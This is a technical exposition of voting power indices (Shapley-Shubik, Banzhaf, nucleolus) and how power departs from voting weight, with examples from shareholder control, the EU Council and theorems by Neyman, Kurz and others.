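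Two companies illustrate how the Shapley-Shubik index differs from the normalised Banzhaf index. The largest shareholder of Sun Life had 22.2 per cent and the next largest 3.5 per cent, while the two largest shareholders of Liberty had 22.6 per cent each. The Shapley-Shubik index of the largest shareholder was 0.28 in Sun Life and 0.25 in Liberty. The Banzhaf index was at least 0.98 in Sun Life and between 0.20 and 0.24 in Liberty, where the two large shareholders could cancel each other out.

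| Largest holding | Companies | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest shareholder | Normalised Banzhaf index of the largest shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 40 per cent | 19 | above 0.9 in three or four | above 0.95 in 18 |
| 30 to 40 per cent | 30 | never above 0.61 | above 0.95 in 11 to 14 |
| 20 to 30 per cent | 85 | never above 0.43 | from 0.16 to 1 |

The results for Sun Life differ because the two indices use different models of voting. If thousands of small shareholders each toss a coin, their 78 per cent of the votes splits almost exactly into 39 and 39, and the side with the 22 per cent shareholder always wins. If they instead share a common probability of voting yes, their yes votes are equally likely to total anything from 0 to 78 per cent. The large shareholder then decides the vote only when that total is between 28 and 50 per cent, which happens 22/78 of the time,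 or 28 per cent.

Leech rejected the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of shareholder power and found no reason to reject Banzhaf's. His verdict on Shapley follows clearly from his criteria, but the Banzhaf index did not do as well as he suggests. It exceeded 0.9 in only 32 or 33 of the 49 companies with a holding above 30 per cent, which falls short of "almost always", although some of the exceptions had a large second shareholder. The experts' thresholds may also have nothing to do with the coin-toss voting that the Banzhaf index assumes. If most small shareholders do not vote, a holder of 22 per cent wins easily without any luck, and Leech notes that company meetings were often poorly attended.

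The test is also about control rather than money. Leech warns against applying his method to the division of profits, where a minority shareholder with an index close to 1 would seem able to take everything from the majority. The companies he studied paid dividends in proportion to shares, whoever controlled the board.

### Are votes like coin tosses?

The coin-toss model makes the testable prediction that large elections should be extremely close. If four million people vote by tossing coins, the margin will almost always be below 0.2 percentage points. The typical margin, as a share of the votes, is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

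Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this prediction with real results. They took the margin in every US state in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to some power of n. The exponent would be −0.5 if votes were coin tosses and 0 if the margin did not depend on size. The best fit was −0.16. Their estimates for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were also all closer to 0 than to −0.5.

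To show where the model goes wrong, they also took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and assembled imaginary states from randomly chosen districts. The exponent was now −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that coin tosses predict. Real states differ because opinion moves together across a state, a region or the whole country. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its vote did not vary like the combined vote of 38 independent states of Vermont's size.

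Defenders of the index reply that it describes rules and does not forecast votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) made this argument in *The voting power approach*, against another critic, Max Albert. In their view, a priori power is mainly useful for designing rules. They point out that France and Italy had equal weights in the EU's Council of Ministers because the governments wanted to give them equal power under the rules, and nobody expected this to make them equally influential in practice.

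Albert had also argued that knowing nothing about the voters is no reason to model their votes as coin tosses, since one could just as well assume that every number of yes votes is equally likely. That is the common-probability model, which leads to the Shapley-Shubik index. Felsenthal and Machover reply that 20 voters, for example, can all vote yes in only one way but can split ten against ten in 184,756 ways, so someone who knows nothing about the voters or the proposal should not expect the two results equally often. This is right if the voters have nothing in common. But someone who knows only that some proposals are popular and others are not should expect lopsided votes more often than coin tosses would produce them.

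Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political circumstances, and they do not suggest extra votes for Utah because it is reliably Republican. But they insist that an a priori model should be right on average. A model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since it can give every voter the same role and still allow neighbours to vote alike. The political theorists Ingham and Kolodny identify another problem with ignoring such patterns, which is that an a priori measure cannot distinguish members of a persistent minority from anyone else.

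The evidence is clearly against coin tosses as a way to forecast votes, but it comes from elections with thousands or millions of voters and does not test the model on a council of five. It does not affect the count of swings, which depends only on the voting rules. It does undermine the claim that the count is a neutral measure of each player's chance of deciding a vote.

The dispute matters most for councils whose members represent populations of different sizes. If n voters each decide by tossing a coin, the chance that any one of them breaks a tie is about √(2/(πn)), which is one in 2,500 for a country of four million voters and one in 25,000 for a country of 400 million. To give all citizens the same chance of deciding the council's vote through their representatives, the larger country's representative needs only ten times the power, although the country has a hundred times as many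 voters. This is Penrose's square-root rule, under which representatives' Banzhaf indices should be proportional to the square roots of their populations. If opinions within a country move together, the chance of a decisive vote is instead roughly proportional to 1/n, and Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes in proportion to population are roughly fair. Napel describes a similar linear rule for decisions along a scale, such as how much to spend. If preferences are correlated within countries but independent between them, each citizen has a chance of 1/n of being the median voter at home, and citizens have equal influence when the representatives' Shapley-Shubik indices are proportional to population.

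## Why does power depart from weight, and by how much?

A player contributes either all of its weight to a coalition or none of it, and the coalition wins if its total weight reaches the quota. A coalition that just reaches the quota wins as much as one with forty votes to spare. Weights therefore affect power only by determining which coalitions win, so any change in the weights that leaves the same coalitions winning has no effect on any player's power.

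Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, show how power can depart from weight with an example of three voters who need more than half of the votes to win. If each has a third of the votes, any two win, so each has a third of the power. If the votes change to 49.9, 48.1 and 2 per cent, any two still win, so each still has a third of the power, although the smallest voter has lost nearly all its votes. But if 0.2 percentage points then pass to the largest voter, it has 50.1 per cent, wins alone and has all the power.

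### One game, many weights

Example A, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], is the same game as [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], because both have the minimal winning coalitions AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. Each index therefore divides 100 the same way under either set of weights, but the weight rule gives two different divisions.

| Division of 100 | A | B | C, D and E, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By weight, from [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] | 35 | 20 | 15 |
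| By weight, from [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1] | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 45 | 20 | 11⅔ |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 44 | 20 | 12 |

Two sets of weights can differ more widely and still give each player the same power. The HKUST lecture notes *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance* include the pair [51; 40, 30, 20, 10] and [51; 30, 25, 25, 20]. In both, the largest player wins with either of the middle two, and without the largest player the other three must all agree. Dividing 100 by weight gives the smallest player 10 in the first game and 20 in the second, but the Shapley-Shubik index gives the four players 41⅔, 25, 25 and 8⅓ in both.

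Kurz draws a general consequence from such pairs. He measures the distance between two divisions by adding up the differences player by player, which gives twice the amount that would have to change hands to turn one into the other. The distance between 40, 30, 20, 10 and 30, 25, 25, 20 is 10 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 30. Now take any index that depends only on the game. It assigns this game one division, p. By the triangle inequality, going from one set of weights to the other by way of p cannot be shorter than going directly, so

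distance from the first weights to p + distance from p to the second weights ≥ 30.

At least one of the two distances must then be 15 or more. The Shapley-Shubik index is 13⅓ away from the weights 40, 30, 20, 10 and 23⅓ from the weights 30, 25, 25, 20. A different index would not avoid the problem, because the argument assumes only that the index does not depend on the choice of weights.

Kurz proves that for every quota, and for any number of players from two up, some game can be represented by two sets of weights so far apart that every index must miss one of them by at least 33⅓. If the quota is above two thirds of the total, two players with weights 66⅔ and 33⅓ need each other to win, and so do two players with 33⅓ and 66⅔. These weights represent the same game but are 66⅔ apart, so every index misses one of them by at least half that distance. If the quota is between one third and two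 thirds, the larger player is a dictator with weights of 66⅔ and 33⅓ and also with 100 and 0, which are again 66⅔ apart. Adding players with no weight extends these examples to groups of any size. Fixing the quota or enlarging the group therefore does not guarantee that power comes close to weight, although limiting both the quota and the largest weight can guarantee it for some indices.

### Power moves in steps

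Kurz and Napel count only eight different weighted games with three players, if games that differ only in the players' names count as one. Some of the eight share the same division of power, so the Shapley-Shubik index can take only four patterns:

- (1, 0, 0), when one player is a dictator;
- (1/2, 1/2, 0), when two players matter equally and the other is a null player;
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), when all three have the same role;
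- (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), when one player needs either of the others, as in Example B.

The normalised Banzhaf index differs only in the last pattern, where it gives (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

Power must therefore change in jumps even when weight changes gradually. Suppose C always has 10 votes, A and B share the other 90, and the quota is 51.

| A's votes | B's votes | Who can win | A's share | B's share | C's share |
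| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 39 | 90 to 51 | B alone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | B with A or C | 16⅔ | 66⅔ | 16⅔ |
| 41 to 49 | 49 to 41 | Any two | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 50 | 40 | A with B or C | 66⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ |
| 51 to 90 | 39 to 0 | A alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A has no power with 39 votes or fewer and all of it with 51 or more. Its 50th and 51st votes each add a third of the gain to its share, while its 45th adds nothing. As A goes from 39 to 51 votes, C's power rises from zero to a third and falls back to zero, although C's votes never change.

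### Choosing weights to reach a given division of power

The designers of a council may start with how much power each member should have and look for a voting rule that produces it. Game theorists call this the inverse problem. It rarely has an exact solution, because a group of a given size has only finitely many possible voting rules but infinitely many possible divisions of power.

Suppose that three partners want Shapley-Shubik indices of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With those numbers as weights and a quota of 51, they get 66⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔, because the two smaller partners together have only 50. This misses the target by a total of 33⅓ percentage points, as do equal thirds. The pattern 50, 50, 0 misses by 40 and a dictatorship by 100. Three partners can produce only these four patterns, so no choice of weights comes closer. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, the same weights and quota give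 60, 20 and 20, which misses by 20.

The number of possible weighted games grows quickly with the number of players. Kurz and Napel report 25 for four players, 117 for five, 1,111 for six and nearly a billion for nine. Even so, Noga Alon and Paul Edelman proved in 2010 that some target divisions of power cannot be matched as closely as one likes under the Banzhaf index, however many players there are. If a few players hold nearly all the power in a game, the division of power is close to one that those few players could have in a game of their own. Suppose the target is 75 for one player, 25 for another and nothing for anyone else. A two-player game can only split power 100 to 0 or 50 to 50, and the target lies halfway between. Kurz (2014), in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, sharpened the bound and showed that the normalised Banzhaf index stays at least 12.5 away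 from this target for any number of players. For groups of up to 11 players, the computed distance is at least 37.8. Kurz left open whether the Shapley-Shubik index has the same limitation.

For small groups, one can solve the inverse problem by checking every game and picking the one whose power distribution is nearest the target. Larger groups need either integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions to a set of inequalities, or a trial-and-error method that adjusts the weights step by step. Trial and error often gives good results, but it may stop at a rule that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists.

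### Moving the quota

Even when the weights stay fixed, the quota can greatly affect the division of power. The table gives the Shapley-Shubik shares for the weights of Example A under every quota above one half.

| Quota | A (weight 35) | B (weight 20) | C, D and E, each (weight 15) | Distance from the weight shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 to 55 | 45 | 20 | 11⅔ | 20 |
| 56 to 65 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
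| 66 to 70 | 50 | 25 | 8⅓ | 40 |
| 71 to 80 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 81 to 85 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| 86 to 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

A player's share can both rise and fall as the quota rises. When the quota goes from 65 to 66, the other four players can no longer win without A, so A becomes a veto player. A and B each gain 10, and each small player loses 6⅔. When the quota goes from 80 to 81, B also becomes a veto player and its share catches up with A's, although A has 15 more votes. From 86 upwards every player has a veto, so the weights no longer affect the shares.

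None of these quotas gives 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, but the average of the shares over all 50 quotas from 51 to 100 is exactly 35 for A, 20 for B and 15 for each of the others. Whatever order the players join in, A's arrival raises the total by 35, so A is pivotal for exactly 35 of the quotas from 1 to 100. In the reverse order, A is pivotal for the mirror images of those quotas, so a quota of 40 in one order corresponds to 61 in the other. Across the two orders and the 50 quotas above one half, A is therefore pivotal in 35 cases out of 100.

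So a player's weight share is its average power over all the quotas, or required majorities, that the group might have chosen. Its actual power differs from that share because a real group has settled on one quota. Napel notes that drawing the quota at random before each vote would also solve the inverse problem exactly for the normalised Banzhaf index, but that nobody seems to use such a rule.

Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed a fixed quota that brings Banzhaf power close to weight. Written as a fraction of the total weight, it is

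quota = ½ × (1 + √(sum of the squared weight shares)).

The formula became the basis of a proposal for the Council of the European Union, known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. For Example A it gives a quota of 74 per cent. The normalised Banzhaf shares are then 29.4 for A and 17.6 for each of the others, at a distance of 15.9 from the weight shares. That is slightly smaller than the distance of 18 at a quota of 51, but larger than the 9.2 at a quota of 60. Kurz and Napel warn of this problem. The formula treats the total weight of a random coalition as if it could take any value, which is a poor approximation when there are few members.

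### Luxembourg's vote

The best-known example of a gap between weight and power is Luxembourg, which had one vote in the early Council of Ministers but was a null player under the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. *An experimental study on learning about voting powers* (Esposito, Guerci and colleagues, 2010) lists the only two types of minimal winning coalition: all three large countries, or two large countries with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

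| Country | Votes | Weight share | Shapley-Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, West Germany and Italy, each | 4 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands, each | 2 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 |

For the three large countries, power almost equals weight. Luxembourg has 5.9 per cent of the weight but no power, and Belgium and the Netherlands gain nearly all of that share.

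This rule applied to decisions on a proposal from the European Commission. For other decisions, the Treaty of Rome required the same 12 votes but from at least four countries, which gave Luxembourg exactly one swing among the 32 coalitions of the other five. The three large countries had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country, and Luxembourg could be that country. Luxembourg could also block any decision that required unanimity.

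Felsenthal and Machover, in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers*, add that the null vote did little harm in practice, because the treaty postponed majority voting until 1966 and the Council seldom used it in the years that followed. They still call it a blunder, and not the last one. From 1981, Luxembourg had 2 votes while Denmark and Ireland had 3 each, although Denmark had more than fourteen times Luxembourg's population. The quota was 45, and every other country had 5 or 10 votes. Denmark's extra vote could matter only if the countries in favour, other than Denmark and Luxembourg, had exactly 42 votes. But their total always ended in 0, 3, 5 or 8, because Ireland had 3 votes and the rest had 5 or 10. Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg therefore had the same power.

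In an earlier book, Felsenthal and Machover conjectured that the officials who set the votes assumed that power would roughly follow weight. The choice of quota supports this conjecture. Through four enlargements, governments held the quota at about 71 per cent of the votes, apparently to keep things as they were. But if countries vote independently, individual votes balance out more in a larger council, so each enlargement made it harder to reach 71 per cent and pass anything.

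### New members can make old members stronger

When a new member joins, every old member's share of the votes shrinks, but some old members may gain power. Brams and Affuso (1976) called this the paradox of new members in *Power and size* and found real cases in the US Electoral College and the Council of Ministers.

In the game [5; 3, 2, 2], the member with 3 votes has a veto, because the other two have only 4 votes between them. The Shapley-Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If a fourth member joins with one vote and the quota stays at 5, the game becomes [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The two members with 2 votes can now win with the newcomer, so the largest member loses its veto. The indices become 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. For each member with 2 votes, the share of power rises from 16⅔ to 25 per cent, although its share of the weight falls from 28.6 to 25 per cent. Its normalised Banzhaf index also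 rises, from 20 to 25 per cent.

The same newcomer can instead help the largest member. If the original three decide by simple majority, the game is [4; 3, 2, 2] and each has a third of the power. When the fourth member joins, a simple majority becomes 5 of 8 votes, which again gives [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The largest member's share of the power rises from 33⅓ to 41⅔ per cent, while its share of the weight falls from 42.9 to 37.5 per cent. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, found the paradox in both comparisons, in a bargaining model and in the laboratory.

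In an extreme example from HKUST's notes, three members have 100 votes each and a fourth has one, and a simple majority is 151 of the 301 votes. The small member is a null player, because any two large members win without it and one large member with it has only 101 votes. If another member with 100 votes joins, a simple majority becomes 201 of 401. Two large members are now one vote short, and any three of the five members win. The small member's power rises from zero to a fifth, the same as everyone else's.

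An old member can gain power when new members join, which is known as the paradox of new members. The new members take a share of the power, but they also change which coalitions win, and an old member may gain more from this than it gives up. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent (2 votes out of 58), but it gained power because it was no longer a null player. Hosli, in *Admission of European Free Trade Association states to the European Community*, calculated that a later round of enlargement would again raise Luxembourg's power and lower that of every other member. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, reached a similar result for past enlargements with a standard model of majority bargaining instead of power indices. In that model, most members would have favoured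 the enlargement of 1981 even if the budget to be divided had stayed the same. In bodies of moderate size, though, the average gain from the paradox is small.

### Splitting one player into several

A player can also change its power by dividing its weight among several identities, as when a party splits in two before an election or one person opens several accounts online. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) uses games with three players of weight 2 to show that splitting one player into two of weight 1 can raise, lower or not change its total power.

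| Game before the split | Game after the split | Player's Shapley-Shubik share before | Combined share after | Combined normalised Banzhaf share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [6; 2, 2, 2] | [6; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 33⅓ | 50 | 50 |
| [5; 2, 2, 2] | [5; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 33⅓ | 16⅔ | 25 |
| [4; 2, 2, 2] | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |

With a quota of 6, everyone must agree, so all players get equal shares, and a player who splits into two gets more in total. With a quota of 5, the other two players need only one of the halves, so either half can replace the other, and both are weaker.

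Splitting a player in two can also raise its share under one index and lower it under the other. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the player with 2 votes has a Shapley-Shubik index of 40 per cent and a normalised Banzhaf index of 29.4 per cent. If it splits into two players with one vote each, all six players are equal and its two halves together have 33⅓ per cent under either index. Splitting therefore reduces its share by a sixth under the Shapley-Shubik index and increases it by about an eighth under the Banzhaf index.

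Aziz and colleagues prove that when one of n players splits into two, that player's Shapley-Shubik index rises at most by a factor of 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, and falls at worst to 2/(n + 1) of what it was. For three players these limits are 3/2 and 1/2, which the games with quotas of 6 and 5 reach exactly. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, a split into two can at most double a player's share. Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. This gives some protection against manipulation, but not in a small council, where a player can try every split.

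A player can also take over another player's weight. This never lowers its Shapley-Shubik index, but it can lower its normalised Banzhaf index. In [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the largest player has 33 of the 69 swings, or 47.8 per cent. If it takes over a player with weight 1, the game becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] and it has 17 of the 36 swings, or 47.2 per cent.

Division by weight has none of these problems. A player with 15 per cent of the weight gets 15 per cent of the gain, even if it splits into ten players. If it takes over another player, its share rises by exactly that player's share.

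### The Council of the European Union today

The Council no longer gives each state a fixed number of votes. A decision normally needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking group must also include at least four states, but this rule has almost no effect on the indices. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated both indices for every member from 2023 population figures.

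| Country | Share of population, per cent | Shapley-Shubik index, per cent | Normalised Banzhaf index, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 18.81 | 18.14 | 12.21 |
| France | 15.18 | 13.60 | 10.08 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.64 | 6.21 |
| Belgium | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3.08 |
| Denmark | 1.32 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Luxembourg | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.74 |

Luxembourg once had voting weight but no power. Its share of power is now nearly 12 times its share of the population under the Banzhaf index, and nearly six times under the Shapley-Shubik index. Small countries gain because the 55 per cent test counts every state equally. A country's normalised Banzhaf index is roughly halfway between its population share and an equal share of 3.7 per cent. Dividing by this index instead of by population shifts 21.6 per cent of the total from the seven largest countries to the other 20.

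The Shapley-Shubik index moves only 7.7. When countries join in random order, the first 15 hold about 56 per cent of the population on average, so the group usually passes the test on the number of states before it reaches 65 per cent of the population. The pivotal country is then the one that brings the group to 65 per cent, which favours large countries.

Whether France and Germany would gain by always voting together depends on which index is used. Their combined Shapley-Shubik index would rise from 31.7 to 41.1 per cent, but their combined normalised Banzhaf index would fall from 22.3 to 18.4 per cent. The normalised index would fall because the other countries' absolute Banzhaf indices would rise, while the pair's combined absolute index would stay the same, as it does in any merger of two players.

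Kovács and colleagues also calculated how enlargement would affect power. If the six Western Balkan countries joined, the EU would have 33 members but only 3.9 per cent more people. The smallest current members would gain power, which is the paradox of new members again, and the largest would lose it. Rounding is part of the reason. Since 55 per cent of 33 is 18.15, a decision would need 19 states, or 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent today, so the test that favours small countries would become stricter. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, a decision would need 20 of 36 states, which is 55.6 per cent again, and every current member would lose power. Germany's Shapley-Shubik index would fall from 18.1 to 15.6 per cent. Ukraine, with 8.0 per cent of the population, would have 6.8 per cent of the power under the Shapley-Shubik index and 5.4 per cent under the Banzhaf index,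 ranking fifth, just ahead of Poland.

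## When is the weight share a good stand-in for power?

A player's Shapley-Shubik index is close to its weight share if the group is large, no member holds much of the weight and the quota is not extreme. The Banzhaf index is close to the weight share only under stricter conditions, the most important being a quota of one half.

### The average over all quotas

In Example A, the Shapley-Shubik index averaged over the quotas above one half equals the weight share. Additivity gives a short proof that this holds for any whole-number weights. Let the weights add up to W, and let the quota take each value from 1 to W, which gives W games with the same players. In the sum of these games, a coalition of weight 4 is worth 4, because it wins at quotas 1 to 4 and loses at all higher ones. In the same way, every coalition is worth its weight.

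In the summed game, a player of weight w_i adds w_i to any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is w_i. By additivity, this value is also the sum of the player's indices in the separate games:

index at quota 1 + index at quota 2 + ... + index at quota W = w_i.

Dividing both sides by W gives an average index of w_i/W, which is the weight share. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 there are six quotas:

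| Quota | Who can win | A (weight 3) | B (weight 2) | C (weight 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anyone alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A alone or B alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | A alone, or B with C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | A with B or C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 5 | A with B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | Only all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Few groups would choose a quota of 3 or less here, since two opposing coalitions could then both win. But the indices at quotas 1, 2 and 3 are the same as those at 6, 5 and 4 respectively, so the average over quotas 4, 5 and 6 alone is also the weight share.

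The absolute Banzhaf index has the same property, because a player who adds w_i to every coalition adds w_i on average, however one weights the coalitions. A's absolute indices at the six quotas are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 3. The normalised indices lack this property. They add up to about 2.87 for A, 2.07 for B and 1.07 for C, because normalising divides the indices by a different total at each quota.

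### The same sum in a bankruptcy

The sum also has a meaning if it stops before the last quota. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, study a firm that owes more than it has. Suppose it owes A 3 coins, B 2 and C 1. Under a rule Barry O'Neill described in 1982, the creditors arrive in random order and each collects its full claim until the money runs out. Each creditor's average payment is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition is worth whatever remains after the other creditors have collected their claims.

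The second coin goes to the creditor whose arrival brings the total claims to 2 or more, who is the pivotal player at a quota of 2. The same holds for every coin, so a creditor's payment from an estate of E coins is the sum of its Shapley-Shubik indices at the quotas from 1 to E. An estate of 2 coins gives A and B 5/6 each and C 1/3. A gets no more than B, although it has a larger claim, because neither can collect more than the 2 coins available. If the estate covers all W coins of claims, everyone collects in full, so each creditor's indices at all W quotas sum to its claim.

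An estate of 3 coins gives the creditors 1½, 1 and ½, which is half of each claim. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that this happens whenever the estate is half of the total claims, because the amounts a creditor receives in any order of payment and in the reverse order then add up to its full claim. The Shapley-Shubik index at a quota of q gives each creditor's share of the q-th coin, while the weight share gives its share of all the coins.

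### Large groups and the Shapley-Shubik index

A real group uses one quota, so the average does not guarantee that weight shares are close to power under its actual rule. Abraham Neyman proved such a guarantee for large groups in 1982. In Kurz's restatement, Δ is the largest weight share and q is the quota as a fraction of the total weight. For any ε > 0, there are positive numbers δ and K such that, if Δ < δ and q lies between KΔ and 1 − KΔ, the absolute differences between each player's Shapley-Shubik index and weight share add up to less than ε. Neyman's proof does not give usable values of δ and K.

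The common-probability model of voting, which leads to the Shapley-Shubik index, makes the theorem plausible. In a large group without big members, the model makes the share of weight in favour about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. A player with 2 per cent of the weight decides the vote when the others' support falls in the 2 percentage points just below the quota, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

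The argument fails if the quota is too close to 0 or 100 per cent. When everyone must agree, for example, all members have equal power, whatever their weights. The theorem therefore requires the quota to differ from both 0 and 100 per cent by a margin that depends on the largest weight.

A small total distance also does not mean that every member's power is close to its weight. In Kurz's example, taken here with 50 members, 49 members have two votes each and one has a single vote, for a total of 99. At a quota of 50, any 25 of the larger members win, and the small member is a null player. At a quota of 51, any 26 members win, so every member has 2 per cent of the power, which is about twice the small member's weight share. The distance is only about 2 out of a possible 200 in both cases, because the small member's power and weight share are both small.

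The total distance is more informative about a whole class of identical members. If the distance is ε and the members with a given weight together hold a fraction α of the total weight, the ratio of their power to their weight is within ε/(2α) of 1. For example, if the distance is 0.02 and the class holds a tenth of the weight, each member's share of power is within 10 per cent of its share of weight.

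### The Banzhaf index needs a quota of one half

Lionel Penrose believed that a similar result held for his own measure of power. He thought that with a quota of one half, the ratio between two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows and the largest weight share shrinks. This idea later became the Penrose limit theorem, and Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved special cases of it in 2004.

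*A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) gives conditions under which the ratio of two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio of their weights as the group grows. The weights must come from a finite list of whole numbers. Some of them must keep recurring as the group grows, and these recurring weights must have no common divisor above 1. The voters with each recurring weight must together always hold at least some fixed fraction of the total weight, while all other weights may appear only a limited number of times. The limit then holds for any two voters with recurring weights.

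If the voters toss coins, the weight in favour of a proposal roughly follows a bell curve centred on half of the total. A voter of weight w_i decides the vote when the others' support falls in a window of width w_i just below the quota. At a quota of one half, this window lies near the peak, where the curve is almost flat, so a voter with twice the weight is decisive in about twice as many coalitions.

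At other quotas, the Banzhaf index differs from the weight shares even in very large groups. Kurz's example has equal numbers of voters with weight 2 and weight 1, so the heavier voters hold two thirds of the weight. The table shows the index's distance from the weight shares at a quota of 75 per cent.

| Number of voters | Distance of the Shapley-Shubik index | Distance of the normalised Banzhaf index |
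| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Very large | close to 0 | about 4.5 |

As the group grows, the Shapley-Shubik index approaches the weight shares, while the Banzhaf index moves away from them. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin toss, and in a large group coin tosses almost never produce 75 per cent support. The rare coalitions that come near this quota already contain about 79 per cent of the heavy voters but only 66 per cent of the light ones. Heavy voters are therefore less often left outside, where they could join and swing the result, and a heavy voter has only about 1.8 times the power of a light one. The distance between the Banzhaf index and the weight shares grows to about 15 at a quota of 90 per cent and 33⅓ when everyone must agree. The Shapley-Shubik index does not have this problem because it gives all voters the same uniformly drawn probability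 of support, which makes 75 per cent support as likely as any other level.

Even with a quota of one half, the weight share can be a poor stand-in for power if the weights are very unequal. In another of Kurz's examples, one shareholder has 20,000 votes, just under 1 per cent of the total, and two million others have one vote each. If the small shareholders vote by tossing coins, their yes and no votes usually differ by no more than about 2,000, so the large shareholder decides practically every ballot. The large shareholder has nearly all of the normalised Banzhaf power but about 1 per cent of the Shapley-Shubik power.

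Such a group does not contradict the theorem of Lindner and Machover, which compares only voters whose weights recur. But it rules out a Banzhaf version of Neyman's theorem, because the distance can be close to its maximum of 200 however small the largest weight share is. Kurz conjectures that at a quota of one half, the distance is at most a constant times the largest weight share times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If so, weights would be a reliable guide to Banzhaf power at that quota in large groups whose members have similar weights.

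### How large can the error be?

Neyman's theorem does not tell a group of a given size how far its weight shares may be from power. Kurz gives explicit limits of the form

distance ≤ 100 × c × Δ / min(q, 1 − q),

where Δ is again the largest weight share, q is the quota as a fraction of the total weight, min(q, 1 − q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and c is a constant that depends on the measure of power. The factor of 100 expresses the distance in units of a joint gain of 100.

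For the nucleolus, Kurz proves the limit with c = 2. Division by weight gives every winning coalition at least the fraction q of the gain, so no winning coalition is more than 1 − q short of the whole. The nucleolus minimizes the largest shortfall, so it also gives every winning coalition at least q. Now suppose we add players to a coalition one by one, starting with those who receive least relative to their weight, and stop when it wins. The coalition receives at least q, and its weight is less than q + Δ because the last player added at most Δ. As a group, the players whom the nucleolus treats worst therefore receive less than Δ below their combined weight share.

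For the Shapley-Shubik index, Kurz conjectures a limit with c = 5 but does not prove it. Among all weighted games with up to nine players, written with the smallest possible whole-number weights, the largest c needed was 0.78. In the worst case, one player holds half of the weight and wins alone, while the others have equal weights and win without that player only if they all agree. Kurz expects c to stay below 1 in larger games written with the smallest whole-number weights, and adds 4 to cover any other weights that represent the same game. For the Banzhaf index, no limit of this form can exist, even at a quota of exactly one half. In games like the one with the 20,000-vote shareholder, the largest weight share can be arbitrarily small while the distance is still close to 200.

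In an assembly whose largest member has 2 per cent of the votes and whose quota is 60 per cent, the distance for the nucleolus is at most 100 × 2 × 0.02/0.4 = 10, so dividing by weight instead would move at most half of that, or 5 out of every 100. If the conjecture is right, the distance for the Shapley-Shubik index is at most 25. In Example A, with a largest share of 35 per cent and a quota of 51, the limit for the nucleolus is 143 out of a possible 200, which is too loose to be useful. To guarantee a distance of at most 10 at a quota of one half, no member may hold more than 2.5 per cent of the weight for the nucleolus or, if the conjecture is right, 1 per cent for the Shapley-Shubik index. That requires at least 40 members for the nucleolus and 100 for the Shapley-Shubik index.

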